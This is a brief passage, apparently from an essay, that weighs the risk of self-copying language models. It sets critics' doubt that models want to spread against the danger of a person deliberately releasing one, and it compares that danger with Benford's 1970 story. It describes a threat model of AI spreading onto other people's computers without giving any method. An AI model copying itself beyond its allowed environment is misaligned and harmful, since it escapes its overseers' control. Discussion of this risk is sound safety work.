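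The critics' strongest point is that nobody has shown that a language model wants to live on other people's computers. But the first danger that Air and colleagues discuss is that a person could deliberately release a self-copying model, which would not need any wishes of its own. In Benford's 1970 story, Sapiro similarly plans to release a self-copying program that has no wishes, and to sell the cure.
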